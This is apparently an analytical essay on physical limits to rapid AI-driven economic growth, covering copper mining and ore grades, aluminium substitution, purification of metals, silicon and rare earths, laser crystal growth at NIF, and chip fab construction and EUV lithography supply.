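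Costs might rise much more suddenly in very poor rock. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper occur in two different forms. In ordinary ore, the copper is in separate mineral grains that a mill can free and flotation can collect. In common rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and a plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically to get them out. Skinner thought there was little copper in between. The hypothesised barrier between the two forms lies at a grade of about 0.1% copper, and below it the energy needed might jump by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Conventional mills already work poorly below about 0.2%.

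Binder estimates how soon a growing economy would reach that point. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so an economy twice as large would need roughly another 800 million.

| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 |
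| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 |

The last row is doubtful. Binder writes that the calculation probably breaks down there, and a grade of 0.15% is below the practical limit he gives for ordinary mills. The total amount of copper is also a problem. Ten times today's stock would be 8,000 million tonnes, or 7,200 million more than people have mined so far. Binder puts all the copper still in the ground at mineable grades, including undiscovered deposits, at 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes. An economy ten times the size of today's would therefore have to use less copper per unit of output. Binder also warns that he wrote the appendices with a lot of AI help and that they are less polished than his main text.

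### How a three-year build fits with yearly doubling

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for Forethought, estimates that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology. A critic objected online that mines take far longer to open, with over a decade of exploration and studies followed by 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction.

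Tom Davidson asked in reply how much of that was bureaucracy, and how fast robots could do the work if they never stopped and had ten times the money. He also argued that even if a mine always took three years to build, the economy could double more often than that, because robots could double every year and builders could open enough mines in each three-year cycle to multiply capacity by eight.

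Suppose that demand for copper doubles every year and every mine takes three years to build. In three years the economy will need eight times today's mining capacity, so builders must already have seven times today's capacity under construction. In general, if a mine takes L years to build and demand doubles every D years, the capacity under construction must be 2^(L/D) − 1 times the capacity in operation.

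If mining capacity doubles every year and each mine takes three years to build, the mines under construction must total seven times existing capacity. If builders spread the work on each mine evenly over the three years, they do a third of this work each year, equivalent to building 2.33 times existing capacity. If mines took no time to build, they would need to build only 0.693 times existing capacity a year. The delay therefore multiplies the amount of mine-building by about 3.4. Davidson thinks the economy could afford this because mines cost much less than the rest of industry.

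But his answer depends heavily on the three-year build time. If mines took five years to build, the capacity under construction would have to be 31 times the capacity operating. If every mine took 16 years, as copper mines now do from discovery, the multiple would be over 65,000. Capacity can double every year only if builders already have a stock of explored deposits or can cut the time for exploration and permits to a small fraction of what it is now.

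Starting the expansion is also much harder than sustaining it. In the table below, today's capacity is 1, no extra mines are under construction at first, and builders begin as many as they need at the start of each year.

| Year | Demand | Operating | New mines started | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 31 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 56 |
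| 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 112 |

The new mines produce no copper before year 3, and just before the first ones open, demand is almost eight times supply. From year 3 onwards, supply keeps up with demand, and the capacity under construction is always seven times the operating capacity.

Even this table is too optimistic, because it has builders starting seven times the world's present copper capacity on the first day. Today's makers of trucks, mills and excavators would have to expand before they could equip so many mines at once, so the gap would last longer than three years. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds a similar pattern for a whole economy. Construction delays lengthen the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four, while later doublings come faster.

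The mining industry is not preparing for anything like this. According to Manalo's 2026 study, some mines due to open from 2026 onwards now face delays of up to five years, and some companies have stopped giving dates. Bonakdarpour and colleagues repeat a more dramatic forecast from S&P's earlier work, that the world must produce more copper between 2022 and 2034 than in the previous 120 years. This is hard to believe. If people have mined about 800 million tonnes in total, nearly all of it since 1900, output would have to average almost three times today's 23 million tonnes a year. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would raise the average over 12 years by only about a fifth.

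Scrap could fill some of the gap. The copper now in use equals about 35 years of mining, so recovering 3% of it would provide as much metal as the world's mines do in a year. But most of it is in wires, pipes and motors that people still need. An economy could also use copper for robot factories first and make fewer cars and houses. Recycling and redirecting copper would both help more with the first doubling than with the third.

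### How much poorer ore would slow growth

Binder's main text covers the period after this difficult start, when an automated economy is growing steadily. He begins with a growth rate of 0.79 a year, which he derives from official statistics on what industries buy from each other. He then supposes that mines and wells need 2, 5 or 10 times as much capital, meaning plant and machinery, to produce the same output.

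| Capital needed | Growth with all mining and drilling affected | Doubling time | Growth with only oil and gas affected | Growth with only copper, nickel, lead and zinc affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 times | 0.70 | 12 months | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 5 times | 0.50 | 17 months | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Most of the slowdown comes from oil and gas, because they use far more capital than metal mining does. Metal stays in use and people can recycle it, but they burn most of the oil they extract. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels of oil remain. Building an economy five times the size of today's would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, so the economy would have to switch to other sources of energy as it grew.

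Binder thinks copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would reduce growth by about 0.02 a year, lengthening the doubling time by about eight days. He thinks even this is an overestimate, because manufacturers would use less of any metal that became expensive.

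This result also helps answer the critic's question to Davidson about who would finance the mines if interest rates soared. A delay in building a mine has much the same effect as a higher price for it. Suppose copper mines need three times the capital because the ore is poorer, and builders have to do 3.4 times as much work because each mine takes three years. Multiplied together, these make a factor of about ten, and Binder's table shows growth of 0.77 in that case. Copper could become very expensive to mine without slowing a steadily growing economy much, because mining it is a small part of the economy's work.

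But the 0.02 applies only for a few years. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a later article for general readers, says that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's and that mining is only about 1% of output. The claim about minerals is easier to accept for iron than for copper. If copper production doubled every year, it would use up today's reserves in the sixth year and all the copper that Binder thinks is left at mineable grades by about the end of the eighth. Higher prices would add to the reserves by making poorer ore worth mining, but with production doubling every year, twice as much copper would last only about one year longer. Builders would have to find a way to use much less copper before it ran out.

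### Replacing copper with aluminium

Binder argues that aluminium limits how expensive copper can become, because most electrical uses would switch to aluminium if copper's price rose far enough. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs only half as much.

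The amount of aluminium needed is manageable. If half a tonne of aluminium can replace a tonne of copper, replacing all 23 million tonnes of yearly copper output would take about 11.5 million tonnes of aluminium. Smelters worldwide already make more than 70 million tonnes a year. At 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, the extra metal would need about 170 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, well under 1% of what the world generates. Each further doubling of the economy would double these amounts, so smelters and power plants would be in short supply instead of copper ore.

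Some uses would be harder to switch to aluminium than power lines. Aluminium wire has to be thicker, so a motor wound with it needs a larger steel core, and Binder estimates that aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times larger and heavier for the same output. The extra size and weight hardly matter for a pump bolted to a factory floor, but they matter more in a robot's arm, where each motor has to carry the motors beyond it. Aluminium also quickly forms an oxide layer that conducts badly, so joints between wires need special connectors. Engineers know how to deal with these problems, but manufacturers would have to redesign many products and the machines that make them. The option of switching to aluminium is therefore a convincing reason to think that a copper shortage would not stop growth after several doublings, though it would help less in the first year or two, when factories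 still had equipment made for copper.

Some metals have worse substitutes than copper does. Many strong electric motors use magnets containing dysprosium, a rare earth element that keeps the magnets working at high temperatures. Ores contain so little dysprosium that producing much more of it would mean processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. Ferrite magnets, the common alternative without rare earths, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Binder estimates that an economy five times today's size would need about four times as much mining capital per tonne of dysprosium as today, compared with twice as much per tonne of copper.

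Nickel and cobalt pose less of a problem. Some batteries already contain no cobalt, and lumps of metal-rich rock on one part of the Pacific floor hold more of both metals than all the reserves on land. The same rocks contain about 230 million tonnes of copper, equal to about ten years of production at today's rate. Nobody had mined them commercially by 2025, which Binder attributes to unfinished international rules rather than to the technology.

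## Purifying metals, silicon and crystals

Copper from a smelter is about 99.5% pure. Electrical wire needs purer copper, because even traces of elements such as arsenic make it conduct noticeably worse. Refiners therefore purify the copper again, which takes about a week at an ordinary refinery. Silicon, rare earths and the crystals in large lasers also need slow purification. In each case, atoms have to move from one material into another in an orderly way, and hurrying them tends to let impurities in. Purification is therefore the kind of physical work most likely to have a minimum duration.

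### A week to grow a copper plate

The smelter casts its copper into slabs called anodes. At the refinery, workers hang the anodes in tanks of copper sulphate and sulphuric acid, with a thin metal sheet called a cathode between each pair. An electric current dissolves copper from the anodes and deposits it on the cathodes. Gold and silver don't dissolve, so they sink to the bottom of the tank, while nickel and iron dissolve but stay in the liquid. The copper on the cathodes is about 99.99% pure.

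Faraday's law gives the speed of this process:

m = M × I × t / (n × F)

Here m is the mass of metal deposited, M is the mass of one mole of it, I is the current, t is the time, n is the number of electrons each ion needs, and F is 96,485 coulombs per mole of electrons. A typical refinery runs at about 300 amperes per square metre of cathode. The calculation for one square metre over one day follows.

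1. The surface receives 300 × 86,400 seconds, or about 25.9 million coulombs.
2. Each copper ion needs two electrons, so a mole of copper takes 192,970 coulombs. The day's charge deposits about 134 moles.
3. A mole of copper weighs 63.5 grams, so the deposit weighs about 8.5 kilograms.
4. A cubic metre of copper weighs 8,960 kilograms, so the layer is about 0.95 millimetres thick.

After seven days the layer is 6.7 millimetres thick, and a cathode with one square metre of surface on each side has gained almost 120 kilograms. Real refineries collect a few per cent less because some of the current deposits no metal.

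In principle, doubling the current would halve the time. But the current uses up the copper ions next to the cathode, and new ones have to diffuse through a thin layer of almost still liquid to replace them. The highest current per square metre that diffusion can support is

j = n × F × D × c / δ

where D measures how fast the ions diffuse, c is the concentration of copper in the liquid and δ is the thickness of the still layer. Trouble starts well below this limit. A small bump on the plate sticks out into liquid that contains more copper, so it grows faster than the surface around it and becomes a bigger bump. Branching growths called dendrites trap impure liquid between them, and a long one can touch the anode and short-circuit the tank.

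Stirring makes the still layer thinner, and some refineries direct the flow well enough to run at more than 400 amperes per square metre. At 400, a plate takes just over five days. Makers of copper foil for circuit boards use more than ten times that current per square metre, but they start with copper that is already pure, pump the liquid past at high speed and need a layer only a few hundredths of a millimetre thick.

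Adding tanks raises a refinery's throughput in proportion, but copper does not deposit any faster on each plate. A refinery needs about 32,000 square metres of cathode surface to make 100,000 tonnes of copper a year, which is 16,000 plates with one square metre on each face.

Each plate takes a week partly because refineries let the copper grow thick to save the labour of lifting, washing and stripping the plates. Robots could strip them every day, when the layer was just under a millimetre thick, and the tanks would produce nearly the same tonnage. The first copper would then leave a new refinery after one day. The amount of copper that a square metre of plate collects in a day is much harder to change, so a fast-growing economy would need a great many tanks.

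### Durations in a robot-run supply chain

Binder estimated how long each step would take in a supply chain that makes and installs solar power equipment. He assumes that robots do all the work, that the factories are next to each other and that materials never wait for a machine, so each estimate includes only processing time.

| Step | Duration | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Copper and nickel refining | 7 days | The current has to stay low enough to prevent dendrites |
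| Installing batteries | 2 days | Installation, the first charge and the wait for sunrise |
| Installing overhead power lines | 1.5 days | Putting up the spans and testing them |
| Installing solar panels | 1 day | Laying them out and waiting for sunrise |
| Firing porcelain insulators | 1 day | Heating and cooling in the kiln |
| Making aluminium by electrolysis | 1 day | Time in the molten bath |
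| Cooling cast steel | 18 hours | The steel has to cool in air until machines can handle it |
| Breaking down hydrocarbons for plastics | 12 hours | The speed of the reaction |
| Most other steps | A few hours | The capacity of the machines |

Copper and aluminium both come from electrolysis, yet copper takes seven times as long. Aluminium smelters work at about 960°C, so the new metal collects as a liquid at the bottom of the cell. A liquid can't grow dendrites, and smelters can use roughly 30 times as much current per square metre as copper refiners. The cell in Binder's design makes about 2.2 tonnes of aluminium a day.

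The seven-day steps barely affect Binder's estimates of growth because he weights each delay by the energy tied up in it, and copper and nickel refining account for only about 4% of that energy. The average delay is about two or three days. This average is right for an economy that already has many batches in progress, but the timing of the first installation depends on the critical path. The nickel in its batteries takes seven days to refine, and installing the batteries takes two more, so the first field with storage would take at least nine days from raw materials.

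Binder's durations also leave out the time that materials spend in lorries and warehouses. He calculates that a few days of waiting at each link in the chain would add up to more time than all the processing. Better scheduling would therefore speed up such a chain more than faster chemistry would.

### Silicon and silicon carbide

Silicon for computer chips has to be far purer than copper, with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. Producers react silicon that is about 99% pure with hydrogen chloride to make a gas, trichlorosilane. They distil it repeatedly to remove compounds of boron, phosphorus and other impurities. Then they mix it with hydrogen and pass the mixture over thin silicon rods heated to about 1,100°C. The trichlorosilane breaks down on the hot surface and deposits pure silicon.

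The rods thicken by at most about a millimetre an hour on each side, so a layer 70 millimetres thick takes three to four days. Producers could speed this up by raising the temperature or supplying more gas, but the rods would grow rough and porous, or the silicon would form dust in the gas instead of settling on the rods. Some producers use a different reactor, in which the gas flows up through a bed of small silicon grains. They can add and remove grains continuously, so the reactor doesn't have to stop and cool after every batch.

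This silicon consists of many small crystals, but a chip needs a single one. To make one, operators melt the silicon in a crucible, touch the surface with a small seed crystal and slowly pull the seed upwards while turning it. The liquid freezes onto the seed and continues its pattern of atoms. A crystal 300 millimetres across, the usual width for making advanced chips, grows by up to about 1 millimetre a minute. At that rate, growing two metres takes 33 hours, and melting and cooling bring the run to several days.

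Heat limits how fast a silicon crystal can be pulled from the melt. Silicon gives off about 1.8 megajoules per kilogram when it freezes. A crystal 300 millimetres wide, growing at 1 millimetre a minute, gains 165 grams a minute and so releases about 5 kilowatts. Most of this heat has to travel up through the crystal and escape from its sides. A crystal twice as wide has four times the cross-section but only twice the side surface for each centimetre of length, so wider crystals generally have to grow more slowly. Pulling a crystal too fast or cooling it unevenly also leaves defects that can ruin chips.

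Silicon carbide crystals grow much more slowly than silicon ones. Manufacturers want silicon carbide for power electronics because switches made from it lose less energy than silicon switches and can work at higher voltages and temperatures. But it doesn't melt at ordinary pressure, so producers can't pull a crystal from a melt as they do with silicon. Instead, they heat silicon carbide powder to over 2,000°C, and the vapour settles on a slightly cooler seed crystal. The crystal typically grows by 0.1 to 0.5 millimetres an hour, 120 to 600 times slower than silicon, so growing one 30 millimetres long takes 2.5 to 12.5 days.

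The low throughput of each silicon carbide furnace matters more than the wait of a week or so, which would not in itself hold back an economy that doubled every few months. At 0.3 millimetres an hour, a furnace growing a crystal 150 millimetres across makes about 17 grams an hour, an amount a silicon puller makes in about six seconds. An economy that relied on silicon carbide would need hundreds of times as many furnaces for each tonne of crystal as one that relied on silicon, and building them would take materials and energy.

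Binder avoids the problem by using ordinary silicon in his power converters. Silicon switches work at lower frequencies, so the converter needs a magnetic core about 2.7 times heavier. For each square metre of solar panel, this adds only about 3.4 grams of iron to a converter that weighs about 30 grams. A slow process matters much less when a slightly worse substitute can do the same job, but not every material will have one.

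### Separating rare earths

Rare earths are hard to purify because they are so similar. Neodymium and praseodymium, for instance, usually occur together, and both form ions with three positive charges. The two ions differ in size by only about 1%, so they react almost identically.

Refiners separate them with solvent extraction. They dissolve the metals in acid and mix the solution with an oily liquid containing a chemical that binds one metal slightly more strongly than the other. The two liquids then separate, and the oil carries away slightly more of that metal. One round of mixing and settling is called a stage. In a plant, the two liquids flow in opposite directions through a long row of stages, so the two metals gradually collect at opposite ends.

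The number of stages depends on the separation factor β, which measures how much one stage changes the ratio of the two metals. Suppose the refiner wants each metal to be 99.9% pure. The ratio must change from 1:999 at one end of the row to 999:1 at the other, a factor of about a million. The smallest possible number of stages is

N = ln(999²) / ln β

| Separation factor β | Minimum number of stages |
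|---|---|
| 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 35 |

A separation factor of about 1.5 is typical for neodymium and praseodymium. The minimum number of stages is enough only if operators send all of the separated metal back into the row. A working circuit has to take metal out, so it needs many more stages, and a plant that separates a whole series of rare earths can have hundreds or more than a thousand.

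A new circuit also has to fill with metal in the right proportions before it produces anything pure. Suppose a circuit has 80 stages and the liquid spends 20 minutes in each. One pass takes about 27 hours. But refiners send most of the metal at each end back through the circuit to improve its purity. If ten times as much metal flows inside the circuit as enters and leaves it, the circuit holds as much metal as enters in about 11 days. Purity then improves gradually, so the circuit might need a month to settle. If the operators find they have set a flow wrongly, they have to correct it and wait again.

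Good calculations could make a circuit settle sooner, but building a second circuit would not. In the 1970s the Chinese chemist Xu Guangxian developed a theory of these circuits that let engineers calculate the number of stages and the flows in advance and build a full-sized plant without the usual intermediate trials. Operators can also start by filling each stage with a mixture close to the one it will eventually hold. An AI could probably improve both methods, since the chemistry is well understood and the flows are easy to measure.

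In mid-2024 the Australian company Lynas announced plans to produce separated dysprosium and terbium at its plant in Malaysia, where much of the equipment already existed. It reported its first dysprosium oxide in May 2025 and its first terbium oxide in June. The whole change took about a year, including the engineering work, so settling (filling the circuits and reaching the right purity) must have taken less than that.

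### Laser crystals that grow ten times faster

The strongest evidence that people can shorten a processing time comes from the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a fusion laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its 192 beams need 576 large crystal plates, according to *NIF Optical Materials and Fabrication Technologies* (Campbell, Hawley-Fedder and colleagues, 2004). Two plates in each beam are potassium dihydrogen phosphate (KDP), and the third is DKDP, in which heavy hydrogen replaces most of the ordinary hydrogen. Some plates control the path of the light, and others convert the light from infrared to ultraviolet.

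Each plate is 41 centimetres square, and many have to be cut at an angle, which requires crystals up to 55 centimetres high. Growers place a seed in a warm, concentrated solution and cool the solution slowly, so that dissolved material settles on the seed. Zaitseva, De Yoreo and colleagues (1997), in *Rapid Growth of Large-Scale (40-55 cm) KDP Crystals*, put conventional growth at 1 to 2 millimetres a day for KDP and at most 1 millimetre a day for DKDP. A crystal for NIF could therefore take more than two years to grow.

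Impurities are part of the reason. When growth is slow, traces of metals such as iron and aluminium stick to the crystal's sides and almost stop them growing. The crystal then grows only upwards, so growers first have to make a seed as wide as the finished crystal.

The rapid method uses much purer salt and a more concentrated solution, so the sides grow as well and the seed can be as small as a cubic centimetre. Before growth starts, operators filter and overheat the solution to destroy specks on which unwanted crystals might form. Zaitseva's team grew crystals upwards at 10 to 25 millimetres a day and produced one about 45 centimetres in every direction in 30 days.

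The laboratory's other documents give similar figures. *Producing KDP and DKDP Crystals for the NIF Laser* (Burnham, Robey and colleagues, 1999) gives about two years for conventional growth and one to two months for rapid growth. *KDP Crystal Growth*, a short description for the public, gives nearly two years for conventional growth and two months for rapid growth, for crystals of up to 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms). A later review, *Developing KH(2)PO(4) and KD(2)PO(4) crystals for the world's most power laser* (2002), puts the new rates at 5 to 10 times the old ones. Going from two years to two months would be a factor of 12, so the public description slightly overstates the speedup but is not misleading.

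The gain was possible because the properties of KDP had not limited the old growth rate. Burnham and colleagues report that a carefully treated solution can hold 35% to 100% more KDP than it normally would, depending on its temperature, without crystals forming spontaneously. Growing crystals at 10 to 20 millimetres a day requires an excess of only 3% to 20%. In small tanks, Zaitseva and colleagues reached 60 to 70 millimetres a day before defects and cracks prevented faster growth.

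The new limit resembles the one in copper refining. If the crystal grows too fast, the solution next to it runs short of KDP, and bumps on the surface grow faster than the hollows between them. The bumps can close over and trap drops of solution, which scatter the laser light. Better stirring helps here too. Burnham's team found that turning the crystal back and forth faster let it grow 20% to 40% faster without trapping solution.

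### How long the faster method took to develop

The growers needed many years of trials before they could save those 22 months per crystal.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Work on rapid growth begins, prompted by Livermore's earlier laser, Nova |
| 1994 | Livermore starts scaling the method up from crystals of about 10 kilograms to 200 to 250 kilograms |
| October 1996 | The team has grown more than ten KDP crystals 40 to 47 centimetres across, and one of DKDP |
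| September 1999 | Large KDP crystals meet all the performance requirements, but large DKDP crystals do not |
| 2003 | Plastic-lined tanks replace bare glass ones |
| January 2004 | Factories are in full production |

*Fusion research improves optics manufacturing*, in Laser Focus World, gives the 1994 date and adds that Livermore worked with the method's Russian pioneer. Scaling up to KDP crystals that were good enough took about five years from 1994, and the whole development took more than 15 years.

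Progress was also slower than the growers expected. Zaitseva and colleagues wrote in 1996 that development was nearly complete. Three years later, Burnham's team still had trouble with stray crystals, which could land on the main crystal and ruin a two-month run at any point. The glass tanks also slowly dissolved in the hot solution and contaminated it with aluminium and iron.

Removing that contamination created a new problem, described in *Advanced Crystal Growth Technology* (Land and Hawley-Fedder, 2005). The first crystals from lined tanks were purer but too short and wide to yield many plates, because they no longer received aluminium from the glass, which had slowed the growth of the sides. The team had to learn how to put back a controlled amount of aluminium, and to do so late in the run, once the solution had cooled below 55°C, because at higher temperatures another chemical in the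 solution bound it. The paper reports more than 25 large runs in lined tanks over about two years.

A grower with a perfect recipe could have skipped nearly all of this work. Without one, the growing time also limits how fast growers can learn. The ten runs from the mid-1990s and the 25 from the lined tanks, at six weeks each, would take four years in a single tank. With 35 tanks, all the runs could finish in six weeks, but no run could be adjusted using the results of another. A good theory would have reduced the number of runs, but Burnham's team could not predict how mixtures of impurities affect growth, so they chose to remove as many as they could.

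Livermore still grew its large DKDP crystals by the conventional method, because many of the fast-grown ones suffered too much damage from the laser's ultraviolet light. Two years per crystal was tolerable because NIF needed only a few. Burnham and colleagues estimated that one suitable crystal yields about 15 DKDP plates, so 13 crystals growing at the same time could supply all 192 beams.

Finishing the crystals also took time. The existing machines for cutting and smoothing the plates were too small and too slow for NIF's schedule, so Livermore began developing new ones in 1997, and some were still being assembled or tested in September 1999. Campbell and colleagues describe four stages for NIF's optics, which also include thousands of mirrors, lenses and glass slabs: development, building the factories, a pilot run of 5% to 10% of the parts, and full production. The programme began in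 1995, and by January 2004 more than 40% of the 7,360 large parts were complete. Suppliers were then making almost 100 a month, a rate at which the rest would take almost four more years. Growing each crystal in one month instead of two would hardly have shortened that time.

### Processing times and the time it takes to open a plant

For most materials, faster chemistry would do little to bring new plants into production sooner, because processing takes days or weeks and building the plant takes far longer. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts construction of most factories at one to two years and the current best for large ones at about six months, citing Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days. Copper refining takes a week, so if a refinery takes 18 months to build, instantaneous refining would cut the time to its first copper by only a little over 1%.

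Some physical processes delay the opening of a plant. Operators have to heat a new furnace slowly so that its brick lining doesn't crack, which Binder expects to take one to two weeks. He estimates that, with abundant robots, most of the plants in his solar supply chain would take two to three weeks in total to build, and the hottest ones up to five. These figures are much less certain than the durations of the steps, because an AI model estimated them and nobody has built such plants nearly that fast. But even if construction took four times as long, the slowest plants would be finished in 20 weeks. Much of the rest of a normal construction schedule must come from waiting for equipment, ordinary working hours, permits and funding.

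Processing time matters much more when the process has to be repeated. Suppose a new technology needs five new tools, each needed to make the next. Each tool contains a crystal that takes two months to grow, and growers succeed only on the fourth attempt at each crystal. The crystals alone would then take 40 months. Getting every crystal right the first time would cut this to 10 months, and a method that also halved the growing time would cut it to five. But as the growers at Livermore found, discovering such a method can take many runs.

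## Building chip factories and making chips

Companies make computer chips on wafers, thin discs cut from crystals of very pure silicon. A crystal takes a few days to grow, but turning one of its wafers into finished chips takes three or four months, and building the factory that does this, called a fab, takes years. The first chips of a better design therefore arrive months after the design is finished, and making far more chips than existing fabs can produce means waiting years for new fabs.

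### Three or four months for a wafer

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film and project a pattern onto it, a step called lithography. Other machines then etch material away or add some, and clean and measure the result. An advanced chip goes through this cycle around 80 times, or more than a thousand steps in total. A common rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days per layer, so 80 layers take about 80 to 120 days. Testing and packaging the chips takes a few more weeks.

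Wafers spend much of this time waiting. If they arrive at a machine at random and its processing times also vary at random, the average time a wafer spends there is

T = s / (1 − u)

where s is the average processing time and u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At a machine that is busy half the time, a wafer spends twice its processing time. At one that is busy 90% of the time, it spends ten times as long. Fabs do better than this because several machines share each queue and managers control the arrivals. Even so, a wafer commonly spends two to four times as long in the fab as machines spend working on it, so a 100-day run contains perhaps 25 to 50 days of processing. Fabs already let urgent wafers skip the queues.

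Shorter queues would help engineers learn faster. A new fab starts with a low yield, meaning many of its chips don't work. Engineers raise the yield by running wafers, tracing the defects and adjusting the machines. If each run takes 100 days, they can complete only three or four full rounds a year, though they often test part of the process separately. Shorter queues would not by themselves increase the number of wafers a fab finishes each month, because the busiest machines limit its output.

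### Building and equipping a fab

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, analysed about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days (just over 22 months) after construction started. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by the fab builder Exyte, gives an average of 19 months in Taiwan, counted from permits and design. Semiconductor Digest reported an Exyte executive's figures for America and Europe.

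| Place | Time | Period measured |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1990–2020 | 20 months | Start of construction to production |
| Taiwan, 2010–2020 | 21 months | Start of construction to production |
| United States, 2010–2020 | 30 months | Start of construction to production |
| Taiwan, recent | 19 months | Permits and design to handover |
| Europe, recent | 34 months | Permits and design to first wafers |
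| United States, recent | 38 months | Permits and design to first wafers |

Exyte's figure for Taiwan includes permits and design but is still lower than VerWey's, probably because a builder hands over a fab before the owner has installed all the machines and started production. By October 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had finished building its second fab in Arizona and was installing machines. It expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least eight months later, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on the company's results. TSMC also announced an additional fab in Tainan, Taiwan, that should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement.

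Exyte estimates that machines account for over 80% of the cost of a fab. A large fab costs more than $20 billion and contains about 2,000 machines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* points out that equipment makers have long backlogs and would have to expand their own factories to deliver sooner. A company that finishes the building early may gain nothing if it then has to wait for the machines.

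The wait for chips also depends on the size of the order. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes that anyone can rent a single AI chip within minutes. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could take months or years to fill an order for around 100,000, because Nvidia would need more capacity from TSMC. Still larger orders need new fabs, which the paper expects to take three to five years.

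### The supply of lithography machines

The most advanced chips need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML, cited by VerWey, says it ships each one in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for the standard type at about 65 machines in 2026. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and in July was looking into another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports 44 machines in 2025 and calculates that the plans would mean about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

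The planned increase would multiply ASML's annual deliveries of machines by two and a half within three years, but the number in use would grow more slowly. ASML had sold roughly 300 by the end of 2025. If they all stay in service, the planned deliveries would raise the total to about 560 by the end of 2028, or by 22% to 24% a year.

ASML is taking orders for 2028, and some buyers are already asking about 2030. In October 2026 its chief executive said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to expand further in 2028 (dpa-AFX, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026). The specialised suppliers ASML depends on, including those that make its mirrors, also have to expand.

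### An estimate that AGI would add little

An engineer who develops AI tools at one of Samsung's American fabs argues that AGI would barely speed up chip manufacturing. The engineer imagines an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed and asks what would still take time.

| Stage | Time now | What the AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Building a fab | 18 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States | Better planning saves 3 to 6 months |
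| Obtaining an EUV machine | 12 to 18 months, of which assembly takes 4 to 5 | Little, since suppliers also have to expand |
| Raising the yield of an advanced process | 1 to 2 years | Much faster analysis, but engineers still need test wafers |
| One run of wafers | Months | Almost nothing |

The engineer thinks simulation cannot replace the test wafers because nobody fully understands how the steps interact. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a fab makes a thousand wafers a day. Materials and testing also cause delays. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and some faults in new equipment show up only after weeks of use.

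The industry association SEMI expects the capacity to make advanced chips to grow by 14% a year. The engineer concludes that it would instead grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year over the next two or three years, and that growth for all chips would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%. Humanoid robots would hardly change this, because machines already move wafers around modern fabs and people mostly do repairs.

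These figures come from multiplying the expected growth rates by 1.2 and 1.3. After three years, advanced capacity would be only 8% to 11% higher than without AGI. The calculation doesn't use the stage times in the table, and the engineer says the 20% to 30% increase is a guess based on experience.

| Yearly growth without AGI | Capacity after three years (today = 1) | The same with growth 30% faster |
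|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.48 | 1.65 |
| 23% | 1.86 | 2.19 |
| 30% | 2.20 | 2.69 |

In the engineer's estimate, raising the assumed growth rate from 14% to 23%, roughly the planned growth in the number of EUV machines, adds more capacity than AGI does. The 14% figure may be too low after 2026. TSMC expects the capacity of its newest family of processes to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), though from a small base, because production began only in late 2025. This growth shows that, even without AGI, the industry can expand faster than the estimate assumes when customers pay enough.

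The argument also doesn't show that long construction times mean slow growth. As with copper mines, a long construction time delays the first extra output, but companies can still grow quickly afterwards by starting more plants each year. The engineer's view is well supported for the next two or three years, since most fabs that will open by then are already under construction. After that, growth depends on how many machines ASML and its suppliers can make. The engineer would reconsider if ASML increased production from 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML plans to make about 110 in 2028, which is only a little over half of that, but the plan doesn't depend on AGI.

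### What could help within months

AGI could get more useful work out of chips well before it could open a new fab. The times below are rough estimates for a capable AI whose owners want chips as soon as possible.

| Change | Earliest effect | New plants needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Better software on existing chips | Days to weeks | No |
| Higher yield in existing fabs | About four months, or one wafer run | No |
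| Upgrades to lithography machines in use | Months | No |
| Chips redesigned to do more work | Five or six months after the design is finished | No |
| New fabs built around the clock | One and a half to two years | Yes |
| Many more lithography machines | One to two years | Yes |

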